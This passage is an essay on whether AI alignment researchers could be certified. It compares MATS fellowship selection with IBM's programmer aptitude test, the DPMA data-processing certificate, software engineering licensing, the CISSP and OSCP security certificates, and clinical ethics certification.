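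The comparison would provide no evidence about the best fellows, who were never close to the cut-off. A staff member at ML4Good, which runs boot camps, said they expect the top three of 15 participants to have more impact than the other 12 combined.

Completing a fellowship also doesn't mean that someone is ready to be hired. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors thought that 77 per cent of the fellows they evaluated could produce a paper for a top conference within a year, but only 41 per cent could get a job offer from an AI safety team. A six-month extension isn't a much stronger sign, because MATS gave one to three-quarters of the fellows in one recent cohort. Employers who want to know more about a fellow's ability have to ask the mentor.

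### Executors, founders and strategists

MATS lets mentors choose their own fellows, and a mentor with a research agenda usually wants someone to carry it out. People who would rather start an organisation or question the agenda may look like worse choices, even if the field needs them more. In the 2023–24 evaluations, mentors thought only 16 per cent of fellows could found a new AI safety organisation within a year.

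In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025), who helps run MATS, argues that the whole field has this bias. He says researchers get more status, higher pay and better access to advisers than people who build organisations. He also thinks the sceptical, cautious people who worry most about AI are often not the sort who start companies. He estimates that the number of working researchers grows by 25% a year, which would make it about six times as large after eight years, but he wants it to be 10 to 100 times as large. New organisations could supervise people whom existing ones have no room for.

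The critic who had complained about the quality of MATS fellows replied that the best organisations came from people who also wrote a lot and had developed their own understanding of the problem. The critic thought young founders without that understanding would probably end up selling vaguely safety-related training material to the big AI companies. The critic also disputed Kidd's claim that a growing field can protect its quality by raising its standards, arguing that some rejected applicants keep trying and learn to look like what selectors want, which makes every method of judging people less reliable. Kidd answered that MATS had raised its standards with every programme and felt little pressure to lower them. He pointed out that its acceptance rate had fallen from 33 per cent in 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. The critic replied that one would expect the rate to fall if more people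 were trying to game the selection.

They largely agree about whom MATS now selects, but Kidd thinks the emphasis on carrying out research is good. Fellows selected this way have still gone on to found organizations. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS, and another mentioned Timaeus, a research group.

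Strategists and theorists may have a harder time. One experienced mentor thought most projects at a recent MATS poster session looked shallow, and said that fellows' careers benefit most from results that other people can easily see. He had spent a three-month internship mostly thinking and produced only a few blog posts, but believed it had helped him think more deeply later. He now looks for fellows who would be happy to do the same. An applicant with no technical background said they had struggled to find a mentor who offered this.

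Most technical organisations that MATS interviewed currently prefer people who run experiments quickly, but a majority expected people who create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. If so, a mentor's opinion of someone who spent three months thinking will probably matter more, because there will be less finished work to look at.

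### If a cheap exam worked, would universities survive?

One writer on hiring in the effective altruism movement gives a general reason to doubt that a short exam could replace any of this. Employers pay graduates much more than other workers. If a two-hour exam could find equally good people among school leavers, a company like Google could test them, train the best for six months and save billions. Companies have had decades to try this and have not replaced universities, so finding good people this way must be difficult.

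The argument has some force, but it assumes that employers would have found and adopted a better method by now. If Google rejected someone who had skipped university to take its exam, other employers would wonder why that person had no degree. Strong students therefore keep going to university, which gives employers a reason to keep asking for degrees, and this could continue even if the exam were just as accurate. American employment law, which makes general tests risky for employers, can't be the whole explanation, since the ruling against Duke Power also covered its requirement for a high-school education.

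A degree may also show things that a two-hour exam can't, such as whether someone keeps working on a difficult project for a year. If that is why universities survive, it is a reason to prefer trial research to exams. The writer points out that a company that trains someone for two years loses its investment if the person leaves for a competitor. Charities may not face this obstacle, because a funder who cares about alignment loses much less when a fellow moves to a different safety organisation. This helps explain why donors are willing to pay for programmes like MATS.

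The writer's own counterexample is the coding boot camp, which they consider as effective as existing credentials for software engineers and far cheaper, though they give no data. A hiring manager replied to the post that they could hire fairly confidently using a reliable work-sample test and an interview, with little regard to credentials. The writer wondered how one manager could do better than all the companies that use similar tests but still care about experience. The manager answered, in effect, that the hiring market isn't that efficient.

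Boot camps show that employers will sometimes accept a substitute for a degree. But a boot camp involves weeks or months of teaching and practice, and its graduates usually still have to take a coding test at the company, so it resembles the fellowship much more than the exam. It also prepares people for work that an employer can check quickly by running the program. Some of the engineering in alignment research can be checked this way, but the theorist's definition can't.

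## Attempts to certify programmers and software engineers

In the 1950s, companies hiring programmers had much the same problem as people who fund alignment research today. The work was new, hardly any universities taught it, and employers disagreed about what made someone good at it. One successful team included a former farmer, a musician, a former secretary and a mathematics graduate, and the mathematician was reputed to be the least competent. When Edsger Dijkstra, later one of the most respected computer scientists, applied to marry, Dutch officials rejected "programmer" as his profession, so he put "theoretical physicist" instead.

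Employers first tried aptitude tests. A professional association then created a voluntary certificate, and much later engineering boards introduced a licence.

### IBM's aptitude test

Employers wanted the tests because they couldn't find enough programmers. In 1967 about 100,000 people worked as programmers in the United States, and one study estimated that companies needed 50,000 more immediately. Recruiters tested people at community centres, and a New York company tested inmates of Sing Sing prison, promising them jobs on their release. *Making Programming Masculine* (Ensmenger, 2010) explains that many people thought programming ability was innate, though nobody could say exactly what it consisted of. Giving thousands of people a written test cost a company much less than interviewing them.

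The most popular test was IBM's Programmer Aptitude Test, which Walter McNamara and a colleague named Hughes developed in the 1950s. Candidates continued number series, completed analogies between figures and solved arithmetic problems. An invented example of a number series is 3, 4, 6, 9, 13, which continues with 18 because the gaps grow by one. A later version of the test took 55 minutes, and candidates lost a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer. The test measured general reasoning rather than programming, so a person who had never seen a computer could do well.

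Estimates of how many employers used such tests vary. *Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test* (Duvall, 1981) summarises two surveys from the early 1960s, in which 71 and 55 per cent of responding organisations tested their applicants. Only about half of those asked had replied, and companies that tested applicants may have been more likely to reply. Ensmenger puts the figure for such tests at 80 per cent. In *Programmer aptitude?*, on his blog The Computer Boys, he adds that about half of those employers used IBM's test, which would be about 40 per cent of all employers. He also reports that more than 700,000 people took IBM's test in 1967, seven times the number of working programmers. The 700,000 figure comes from McNamara, who had helped write the test, and it probably counts some people several times.

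Few employers checked whether the tests worked. In the second survey, 137 organisations used more than 60 different tests between them, and only three had compared scores with later performance. Duvall collected results from several studies that made this comparison for IBM's test.

| Employer | Programmers | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 52 | Managers' ratings of technical performance | 0.36 |
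| IBM (revised test) | 41 | Supervisors' rankings of overall performance | 0.44 |
| Standard Oil | 161 | Supervisors' ratings of overall performance | 0.31 |
| Eastman Kodak | 13 | Supervisors' ratings of performance | 0.61 |

The highest figure comes from only 13 people and is compatible with a true correlation from 0.09 to 0.87. Combining all four figures by the method used earlier for the MATS coding test gives 0.35, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.46. This is about the same as the modern estimate for tests of general mental ability in ordinary jobs. The true figure may be lower, because researchers are more likely to publish studies that find a correlation, and the people who wrote the test ran the two studies at IBM. It may also be higher, because everyone in the studies already had a programming job, which would have narrowed the range of scores.

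In his own study, Duvall compared the test scores of 32 programmers at a tax-processing company with their supervisors' ratings at least ten months later, and none of the test's parts predicted the ratings. But the company had considered only applicants who scored at least 51 out of 95. The sample was also small. With 32 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about three times in five.

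Ensmenger writes that by the late 1960s there was widespread evidence that such tests predicted performance poorly. The results in the table are somewhat more favourable. A correlation of 0.35 leaves 88 per cent of the variation in performance unexplained, so such a test is a poor way to identify excellent programmers, but it can still help an employer with 278 applicants choose ten to interview. A reader of Ensmenger's blog recalled taking such a test in 1978, as an 18-year-old file clerk at a textile company. The reader came fourth out of 278, got one of the trainee places, and was still working in computing more than 40 years later.

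Other readers had worse experiences. One was a senior programmer in the US Army in about 1968, when a new colonel made everyone take IBM's test. The reader failed, as did all the other senior programmers except some who had been drafted from IBM. People who failed a test are perhaps more likely to remember it as absurd than people who benefited from it, so these stories aren't enough to show whether IBM's test worked.

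The cheating is less in doubt. Ensmenger says that fraternities passed around stolen copies, and that anyone who took the test more than once was almost certain to pass. A programmer who took it over twenty times in the early 1970s said on his blog that the questions were identical each time. The correlations in the table probably describe people who hadn't practised like this, and they are weak evidence of what a high score meant once the questions were circulating.

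The programmer took the test so often because each employer gave it separately. Nobody needed to pass it to work as a programmer, and a good score at one company didn't count at the next. In that sense it was never a credential, and it didn't spare applicants repeated testing as a shared exam could have. Applicants also had little chance to show skills that the test left out. Some questions required formal training in mathematics, which fewer women than men had and which many people in business computing thought irrelevant to their work.

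Many employers added personality questionnaires. Psychologists at the System Development Corporation, which trained thousands of programmers for an American air-defence system, found that the most striking difference between programmers and other professionals was programmers' low interest in people. Ensmenger argues that this became self-fulfilling because employers selected detached men who liked mathematical puzzles, such men became common in the profession, and employers then took this as evidence that programmers ought to be like that. He does not test this explanation directly, but it is plausible. According to Duvall's summary, programmers with the typical interests tended to be more satisfied with their occupation, but satisfaction was unrelated to salary growth.

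An alignment exam could go wrong in the same way if its makers started by asking what today's successful researchers have in common, because they might find that most had read the same forum.

### The Certificate in Data Processing

Programmers also wanted a way to tell who was qualified. By the early 1960s they earned high salaries, but they worried that badly trained newcomers would damage their reputation and that accountants would take over their work. In 1962 the editors of *Datamation*, a trade magazine, called for a "certified public programmer", modelled on the certified public accountant. That year the National Machine Accountants Association, which had almost 16,000 members in data processing, announced the Certificate in Data Processing. The association soon renamed itself the Data Processing Management Association (DPMA).

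The exam had five sections of 60 multiple-choice questions and usually took place once a year. It covered data processing broadly and was open to non-members. Candidates needed three years' experience, "high character qualifications" and a prescribed set of college courses, but the association waived the course requirement through the 1965 exams.

The exam began well. Of the 1,048 people who took it in the first year, 687 passed, and by the end of 1965 almost 7,000 had taken it. The insurers State Farm and Prudential officially recognised the certificate, as did the US Army Corps of Engineers, and the city of Milwaukee used it to help set pay grades.

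Then the association began to enforce the course requirement. Candidates had to have studied mathematics, English, managerial accounting, statistics and data-processing systems, plus eight electives from a list of 17. Applications fell by more than 85 per cent. Many experienced programmers had never taken the courses and thought them irrelevant. The association admitted that it had excluded some of the people it had created the certificate for, and relaxed the rule. People with three years' experience before 1965 could take the exam without the courses, and others needed two years of post-secondary education. Applications recovered to almost 3,000 for 1968.

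In 1970 the association announced that candidates would need a bachelor's degree starting in 1972. It argued that employers already expected one, so a certificate that demanded less would lose respect. The head of its West Tennessee chapter complained that he and about a third of his members had become ineligible. Some members of the council that ran the exam didn't have degrees either.

The association's worry was reasonable, because people judge a credential partly by who is allowed to try for it. But requiring a degree removed much of the reason for having an exam, because it excluded the people who had no other credential. An alignment certifier that admitted only people with doctorates would likewise exclude the engineer in Seoul.

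The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society with close ties to universities, opposed the DPMA. The ACM had made a four-year degree a condition of full membership in 1965. Its leaders thought the profession should rest on computer science, while many business programmers thought computer science had little to do with their work. In 1966 the ACM's council considered a resolution warning employers not to rely on exams like the DPMA's, and it objected to the word "professional" in connection with the certificate. The DPMA conceded the same year that it would be presumptuous to claim that the certificate assured competence or that employers should require it.

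After that concession, employers can't have felt much pressure to require the certificate. *Professionalism* (1976), an issue of EDP Analyzer, a newsletter for computing managers, reports that 31,531 candidates had sat the exam by then and 15,115 (48 per cent) had received the certificate. In February 1975 only 675 of 2,096 candidates (32 per cent) received it, compared with the 66 per cent who passed in the first year.

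One explanation for the fall is that good programmers had stopped applying, leaving people who hoped the certificate would make up for a lack of education or experience. If so, a pass would have become weaker evidence of ability even if the questions and pass mark stayed the same. But the fall could also have come from a harder exam or from some candidates retaking it. Ensmenger also reports that most certificate holders worked in middle management, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the certificate mainly attracted weak candidates.

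### Why employers didn't require the certificate

Critics at the time said the exam tested familiarity with data processing instead of competence at it. Someone could recognise the right answers to 300 questions about computers, accounting and management but be unable to write a working payroll program. Employers therefore still had to test whether applicants could program, and they learned little from the exam about whether someone could manage. Fred Gruenberger, a computing educator, said in 1975 that he feared a certified person had either been examined in the wrong things or coached to pass. Given two people from the same school, he would choose the one who seemed brighter, regardless of who had the certificate.

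The exam's makers had given grounds for this complaint about its blueprint. According to EDP Analyzer, none of the computing exams then in use was based on a proper study of the job. A federation of computing societies had only recently carried out such a study for programmers. The study divided programmers into nine categories, with three levels of seniority in each of business, scientific and systems programming. The existing certificate used one exam for all nine. For the study, a panel of experts listed what they thought each job involved, and then 684 programmers reported what they actually did. The two sets of answers differed, though EDP Analyzer doesn't say how.

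Employers may also have had a more selfish reason. EDP Analyzer warned that professional status would probably raise salaries and make it easier for staff to leave. A company that paid for a programmer to earn a respected certificate would be helping its competitors recruit that person. When employers were training prison inmates, they could hardly insist on a certificate that most experienced programmers lacked. These explanations are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. Employers and managers complained most clearly about the exam's content.

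The Dutch experience suggests that employers weren't opposed to computing certificates in general. The Dutch government supported a series of courses, each followed by an exam, that led to certificates in particular programming languages and in business data processing. According to EDP Analyzer, Dutch companies and public bodies used these certificates for hiring, promotion and pay. In Britain, the National Computing Centre ran a six-week course and exam for business systems analysts. EDP Analyzer reported, from hearsay rather than any study, that employers used that certificate too. The Dutch and British certificates were narrower than the American one and came with teaching, and the Dutch ones also had government support, so it is hard to know which of these features led employers to use them.

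By 1975 the DPMA had handed its exam to the Institute for Certification of Computer Professionals, which eight computing societies, including the ACM, had founded. The institute kept offering the exam, but employers never came to expect it. The DPMA had also developed an exam specifically for business programmers, which might have answered some of the critics, but suspended it because so few people took it after the first sitting.

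### The dispute over licensing software engineers

The certificate had concerned only programmers and employers. In the 1990s some engineers argued that the public needed protection too, because software now controlled medical devices, aircraft and power stations. In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers, according to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers.

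Engineers in the United States usually take two exams to get a licence. Graduates take the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, work for about four years, and then take the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) exam in their own discipline. Texas had no PE exam in software. Until 2006 it let some software engineers qualify on experience alone, and after that they had to pass the PE exam in another discipline.

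The ACM refused to support licensing. In 1999 its council called licensing premature and said it wouldn't make software better or more reliable. The ACM had been working with the IEEE Computer Society, a large association of computing engineers, on a committee to establish software engineering as a profession. It left the committee in 2000 because it thought the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing.

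The ACM argued that the public would take a licence as assurance that the holder could do the work safely. To give that assurance, the profession has to know which practices make software safe and be able to test whether someone has mastered them. Civil engineers agree on how to calculate the load that a beam will bear, but software engineers had no comparable way to show that a large program would work, and they disagreed about which methods of writing one were best. The public would therefore trust licensed engineers more without good reason. The ACM also objected that the general engineering exam covered subjects that many excellent software engineers had never needed, so licensing would keep some of them out.

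The IEEE Computer Society thought that enough was known to make a start. It continued to develop a guide to the generally accepted knowledge in the field, and later joined NSPE, the Texas licensing board and IEEE-USA, a related engineering body, in a consortium to promote licensing. The consortium wanted to license only people whose work affects public safety, such as those who work on emergency dispatch systems or the electricity grid. In a Computer Society survey cited in an NSPE press release, nearly 63 per cent of software engineers agreed that people doing such work should be licensed.

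The two sides were partly answering different questions. Someone can agree with the ACM that no exam can guarantee safe software and still think that the engineer responsible for an emergency dispatch system should have to show some basic knowledge. A licensing exam is only supposed to measure minimum competence. The ACM's point about false reassurance is strongest if the public takes a licence to mean more than that, as it often does. The argument would apply even more strongly to alignment, since a company could point to its certified researchers as a reason to trust its models.

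### Eighty-one candidates

The consortium persuaded ten state licensing boards to write in support of an exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which produces the licensing exams that state boards use, then approved the exam. Unlike the 1962 certificate, it was to start from a practice analysis, in which NCEES would survey practising software engineers about the knowledge their work required.

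NCEES first offered the software engineering exam in 2013. When it announced that the exam would end, it reported that 81 people had taken it in the first five sittings, about 16 a year. NCEES rules require a review when an exam has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In April 2017 the software exam had 15, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture, according to NSPE. After the review, NCEES decided to make April 2019 the last sitting.

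NCEES didn't automatically end an exam because few people took it. It kept the agricultural engineering exam, which had only 37 first-time candidates in 2017. The reviewers also considered whether the number of software candidates was likely to grow, and evidently decided it wasn't. They had at least four possible reasons to expect so few.

**Few jobs legally required a licence.** This explanation has the best evidence. Tim Miller, who directed NCEES's exam services, told NSPE that it is hard to get people to take an exam if state boards aren't regulating the profession. Most states also exempt engineers who work only on their own employer's products, which covers a great deal of software. By contrast, construction plans often need a licensed engineer's seal. ASPE's *PE Pass Rates*, which reports NCEES results, lists almost 8,700 first-time candidates for the five civil engineering exams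 and 16 for the software exam.

**Employers didn't ask for it.** This is almost certainly true as well. The United States had more than a million software developers, and if even one large technology company had required the exam for some senior posts, it would surely have drawn more than 16 candidates a year. But the low numbers are the main evidence for this explanation, and no survey of employers seems to exist. It is also hard to separate from the first explanation. Firms that design bridges want licensed engineers largely because the law requires them, and employers of software engineers might have wanted them too under a similar law.

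The Computer Society's survey could easily have misled the consortium. The Society asked people whether software engineers should be licensed if their work affects the public. Someone could say yes while assuming that the question was about other people, or that their own employer would never require a licence. A better question would have been whether respondents would spend several months studying for an exam their job didn't require.

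**The general exam kept people out.** Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, says that many competent software engineers had backgrounds that didn't prepare them for the Fundamentals exam. Miller noted that software engineering graduates who didn't take the Fundamentals exam were unlikely to take the PE exam. The Fundamentals exam must have discouraged some people, such as those who had studied mathematics or taught themselves to program. But graduates may also have skipped it because they saw no use for the licence.

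Computer engineers' degrees usually include the physics and electronics that software developers lack, so the Fundamentals exam should be less of an obstacle to them. Yet their PE exam had only 42 first-time candidates, according to ASPE's figures. The comparison isn't exact, because there are far fewer computer engineers than software developers, but it suggests that dropping the Fundamentals exam might have brought in dozens more people a year. That would have been enough to save the software exam, but far fewer than in civil engineering.

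**The field hadn't agreed on what software engineers should know.** This was an important part of the ACM's case, but it has the weakest support as an explanation for why so few people took the exam. The examiners managed to write an exam, and 10 of the 16 first-time candidates in ASPE's figures passed (63 per cent). That is close to the rates for computer engineering (60 per cent) and electrical power (62 per cent), so candidates apparently didn't find the content unusually unfamiliar. The disagreement may have reduced turnout indirectly, because the ACM might have encouraged its members to take an exam it believed in. There is no evidence that many people stayed away because they thought the questions were wrong.

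Most likely, hardly anyone needed the licence, and the general exam put off some of the few who wanted it anyway. Alignment researchers don't need a licence either, so demand for an alignment exam would also depend on whether employers and funders asked for it. But the programmers' associations had to persuade thousands of separate companies, while a handful of organisations fund or employ much of the alignment field. If three or four of them agreed to accept the same exam result in place of their own first-stage tests, most applicants would have a reason to take the exam.

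### What low take-up can't show

The exam's failure doesn't show that it was inaccurate. Even an accurate test will have few candidates if nobody rewards them for passing. IBM's test had hundreds of thousands of candidates, although it was only moderately accurate and people had stolen the questions.

Too few people took the software exam to show how well it worked. If half of 16 candidates answer a question correctly, the true share among all similar candidates could be anywhere from about 25 to 75 per cent, so the examiners could barely tell an easy question from a hard one. It would have been even harder to learn whether passing predicted better work, because reliably detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes about 190 people and the exam had only 81 candidates. An exam for alignment theorists with a dozen candidates a year would take about 16 years to reach 190, and its questions would have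 changed several times by then.

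## Certification in cybersecurity, clinical ethics and programme evaluation

The Data Processing Management Association's certificate for programmers never caught on with employers, but the association had more success in computer security. In November 1988, its special interest group for computer security brought together several organisations that wanted a certificate independent of any manufacturer's products. The following year they founded a non-profit body, now called ISC2, which had launched the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) by 1994. The certificate had 191,036 holders at the end of 2025, according to ISC2's *2025 Annual Report*. That is more than 12 times the number of people who had earned the programmers' certificate by 1976.

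Clinical ethicists and programme evaluators also tried to certify people while people in each field still disagreed about what competence meant. They chose quite different methods, and far fewer people signed up.

### What the CISSP covers

Candidates answer between 100 and 150 multiple-choice questions in up to three hours. The test is adaptive, so candidates get harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after wrong answers. The questions cover eight areas. Security and risk management makes up 16 per cent of the exam, and the others make up between 10 and 13 per cent each. About 90 per cent of the exam is therefore outside the area of someone who specialises in writing secure software, and a theorist would have a similar problem with an averaged alignment exam.

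Besides passing the exam, candidates need five years of work in at least two of the eight areas, though a degree can replace one year. They must also accept a code of ethics and find a certificate holder to endorse them. People who pass the exam without the experience become associates and have six years to acquire it. Holders renew every three years, either by reporting 40 credits of further education a year or by retaking the exam.

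A practitioner quoted by Dark Reading said that anyone with a good memory could pass the exam, because it covers what is in the study book. He had met uncertified people who knew more about security than some certified ones. The requirement of five years' work experience partly addresses his objection, since candidates can't meet it by memorising. But meeting it shows only that somebody employed the candidate for five years, and mediocre employees can meet it too.

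ISC2 reviews the content every three years with a practice analysis. The 2024 review changed only the weights of the eight areas, and only one area has changed its name since 2015. By contrast, MATS redrew its research tracks in less than two years. The questions under a heading as broad as "communication and network security" can change a lot while the heading stays the same, but the headings have at least given candidates and employers a stable idea of what the certificate covers.

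### Why so many people hold it

Many cybersecurity employers ask for certification. *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025) found that employers expected some professional certification in 50.2 per cent of the job advertisements it analysed, and that the CISSP was one of the two they mentioned most. The US standards agency NIST reported about 215,000 job openings asking for the CISSP or similar certificates in 2018.

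Asking applicants for the CISSP costs an employer almost nothing, because applicants usually pay for it themselves or find someone else to pay. The exam fee is $749, according to ANSI's *Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) Certification*, and holders then pay $135 a year. If every holder pays the annual fee, ISC2 collects about $26 million a year from it, roughly a quarter of its revenue. Once enough applicants have the certificate, recruiters can require it and still fill the post, which gives more people a reason to take the exam.

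The US military created large and reliable demand for cybersecurity certificates. Its Directive 8570 required many security staff to hold approved certificates, including the CISSP. Under the replacement, Directive 8140, the CISSP counts towards 24 work roles, according to ISC2 (2024).

The newer rules place less weight on exams. NIST's *Department Of Defense 8140 Policy Series* (2022) explains that staff need a "foundational" qualification, which demonstrates knowledge, and a "residential" one, which demonstrates capability. The Department of Defense's *8140 FAQ* gives military and civilian staff nine months from starting a role to get the foundational qualification and 12 months to get the residential one. A certificate can satisfy the knowledge requirement, but somebody still has to check that the person can do the job. The department can also hire people before they qualify, whereas a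 funder would want an alignment certificate to help it choose among applicants it doesn't know.

### Do certified people protect computers better?

There seems to be no good study of whether cybersecurity certification improves technical knowledge or job performance. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 1,533 certificate holders, and a significant proportion said that it had improved both. But the survey had no uncertified comparison group, people who have spent money and months on a certificate have a reason to think it helped, and ISC2 sells certificates. The full report, *Cybersecurity Career Accelerator* (ISC2, 2026), also covers why respondents sought their first certificate: 45 per cent said they wanted to gain basic knowledge or skills, and 44 per cent said they wanted to qualify for a job.

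Higher pay doesn't show that certified staff are better at their jobs. According to NIST's 2018 figures, certified IT staff earned 11.7 per cent more than uncertified staff, but some of them may have had more experience, since the CISSP requires five years of it. Employers who believe in a certificate will also pay more for it whether or not they are right.

A better study would be difficult to run. If 4 per cent of companies suffered a serious breach each year, and hiring a certified head of security reduced this to 3 per cent, researchers would need more than 5,000 companies with a certified head and as many without to detect the difference reliably in one year's data. Even then, the comparison could be misleading, because companies that hire certified people may also spend more on security or be more tempting targets.

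### An exam in which candidates break into computers

The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) is for penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Candidates get 24 hours to break into a set of computers, and then have to write a report. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) contrasts this practical test with the CISSP and two other certificates, whose exams it describes as "mostly informational, not conceptual".

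This format avoids most of the marking problems that alignment researchers face. Each computer contains a hidden file that only a successful intruder can read, so two markers will rarely disagree about whether a candidate got in. An unorthodox method earns the same credit as the expected one.

An exam with a few computers still tests only a small sample of the job. If candidates had to break into three computers out of five, someone who could break into 40 per cent of comparable computers would pass about 32 per cent of the time, and someone who could break into 60 per cent would fail just as often. With 25 computers and a pass mark of 13, each of these errors would fall to about 15 per cent, but nobody could finish in a day. Candidates also know that the examiners have left a way in, whereas a tester at work doesn't know whether there is one and has to decide when to stop looking.

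The evidence that OSCP holders are better at the job is no stronger than the evidence for CISSP holders. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) defends certificates as reliable signs of competence by citing employers' preferences and salaries. It also lists serious weaknesses that some OSCP holders in its experiment had found in widely used software. These discoveries are better evidence of competence than salaries, but without a similar list for people who failed the exam, they can't show that the exam identifies the more competent people.

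Employers still mention the multiple-choice certificate more often. On one of the job sites in the 2025 analysis, 270 advertisements named the CISSP and 89 named the OSCP. A practical exam therefore won't necessarily become more popular than a multiple-choice one. These figures don't prove that employers prefer easier tests, because the two certificates suit different jobs, and many more companies need someone to manage security than someone to attack it.

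Supervision matters for both multiple-choice and practical exams. In *CyberCertBench* (2026), the best language models scored at least 80 per cent, a typical pass mark, on questions for a Cisco networking certificate, but only one model did so on questions about a specialised standard for industrial systems. AI agents can now attack real networks, so candidates could also use AI to cheat in a practical exam.

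### When is it too early to professionalise?

In 2013 the US government wanted to know whether it should do more to make cybersecurity a profession, with formal qualifications and perhaps licences. A committee held three workshops with employers, certifiers, students and officials, and heard "almost every imaginable point of view". Some participants said that certificates had advanced their careers. A few said they sometimes left their certificates off their CVs because employers in their part of the field thought less of people who listed them.

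The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) recommends professionalizing a specific occupation, never the whole field at once, and only if two conditions hold.

- **The occupation has well-defined characteristics.** These include stable requirements for knowledge and skill, stable roles and boundaries, clear career ladders, and agreed ethical standards. An occupation doesn't need all of them, but it is readier the more it has.
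- **There is credible evidence that something is wrong with the workforce.** People may lack skills, for instance, or the public may doubt that practitioners are legitimate. There should also be a compelling argument that the proposed measure would fix the problem.

The benefits must then outweigh the drawbacks, and the committee asks three questions about this. Does a measure improve the workforce enough to make up for the people it keeps out? Is the extra information about candidates worth the risk of false certainty about who suits a job? Are agreed standards worth having if they may be out of date by the time everyone agrees, or may discourage people from learning anything beyond them?

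The committee was particularly worried about excluding self-taught experts, some of whom were among the best in the field and might refuse to take an exam. It thought certificates were more useful to small organisations that had nobody able to judge an applicant. These positions are compatible because an employer with its own experts loses more by rejecting unusual candidates who lack a certificate. It could have recognised the good ones, while a small organisation might not have.

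It found a compelling and widely accepted case for certification in only one occupation, digital forensics for use in court. An examiner who recovers deleted messages from a suspect's phone does fairly narrow work, and law and procedure define much of it. Even there, two federal organisations had opposite policies. One wanted all its examiners certified so that courts would believe them. The other discouraged certification, because a capable examiner might fail the exam and a defence lawyer could then use the failure to attack their testimony.

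A National Research Council committee thought it was too early to license cybersecurity workers. It argued that the field has no reliable way to show that a system will work, as the ACM did in the dispute over licensing software engineers. Security has the added difficulty that attackers adapt.

The government had also asked about performance-based measures for assessing people. The committee did not address this because nobody at the workshops had raised it. People in the field were debating whether certificates were worthwhile, but apparently not how to tell who did the job well.

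Most alignment research would fail the condition about well-defined characteristics, because its subfields keep changing and it has no shared code of ethics. A narrow job, such as running an established safety test on a model before its release, would come closer. The report advised against rushing to professionalise a whole field, but it didn't predict failure, and voluntary certificates like the CISSP kept growing while the debate over professionalisation remained unsettled.

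### Judging ethicists by their cases

Suppose a patient is unconscious and the doctors think further treatment would only prolong her dying. Her husband wants to stop, but her son wants to continue. Many hospitals would call a clinical ethics consultant, who talks to everyone, explains what the law and medical ethics allow, and tries to help them reach a decision.

In 2007 Ellen Fox and colleagues estimated that about 29,000 people in American hospitals did clinical ethics consultation, most of them alongside another job, and that only about 5 per cent had completed a fellowship or degree programme in bioethics. *Is individual qualified to perform clinical ethics consults?* (2014) reports that hospitals varied widely in how they decided who was qualified. In *Quality Attestation for Clinical Ethics Consultants*, Kodish, Fins and colleagues wrote that the work was largely unregulated and that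 bioethicists had argued for decades about whether anyone should hold consultants to account.

They wrote that article for the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the field's professional society, which had begun working on a solution in 2011. Under their plan, a consultant would first submit a portfolio with details of their education, letters of evaluation, a statement of their philosophy of clinical ethics, and discussions of cases they had handled. The Hastings Center's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultants* (2013) says the portfolio was supposed to show that a candidate could work independently across many kinds of case. Those whose portfolios passed would then take an oral exam, based partly on the portfolio.

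This is close to what a funder would want from an alignment researcher. An examiner could ask why the consultant spoke to the son alone, or what they would do differently now. But the examiner would rely on the consultant's own account of the case, and might never hear that the son had left the meeting in tears. Repenshek (2014) praised the plan in *Quality Attestation for Clinical Ethics Consultants*, but thought it needed to be clearer about how the portfolios would be used and evaluated.

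In *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants*, Fins, Kodish and colleagues tried the method on 23 portfolios, judged it feasible and found a reasonably wide spread of scores. A test needs some spread to distinguish between candidates, but the spread isn't evidence of reliability, because strict and lenient reviewers can produce it even when the portfolios are equally good. The pilot was also small. With 23 portfolios, if the observed correlation between two reviewers' scores were 0.6, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.81.

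Reviewers' time would also have been a problem. If two reviewers each spent three hours on a portfolio and one hour on the oral exam, assessing 1,000 consultants would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers would need to be experienced consultants, and the field had few to spare.

### The multiple-choice exam that followed

ASBH then surveyed practising consultants about whether they wanted certification and what knowledge and skills they used. Supporters hoped certification would bring respect and money as well as better consultations. Kon, a supporter, said in Relias Media's *ASBH to Address Lack of National Standard for Ethics Consultation* that the quality of care had improved in medicine, nursing and other health professions as they adopted standards and certification. He also thought certification would make hospitals more willing to fund ethics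 services. The medical evidence partly supports his claim about quality, but doctors' results are much easier to measure than ethicists'.

In 2018 ASBH launched the Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified credential, or HEC-C. Candidates need a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of recent experience in healthcare ethics, and they take a multiple-choice exam. They don't submit a portfolio or sit an oral exam.

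One objection is that an exam can't test ethical judgement. An exam can test whether a candidate knows who makes decisions for an unconscious patient who left no instructions. In most American states, the patient's husband comes before her son. But a good consultant might notice that the son is insisting on treatment because he feels guilty about not having visited his mother for two years. He may then need time and a conversation more than an explanation of the law. A candidate could answer every exam question correctly and still miss the son's guilt in a real meeting.

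Ethicists disagree, so an ethics exam might reward people for holding the majority's views. Its makers can avoid much of this problem by testing only matters on which law and professional practice are settled. For example, a competent adult can refuse a blood transfusion even if she will die without it, and a consultant who dislikes that rule still has to know it. Keeping to settled matters makes the exam fairer than MATS's question about ranking AI risks, where an applicant could lose marks for a reasonable disagreement.

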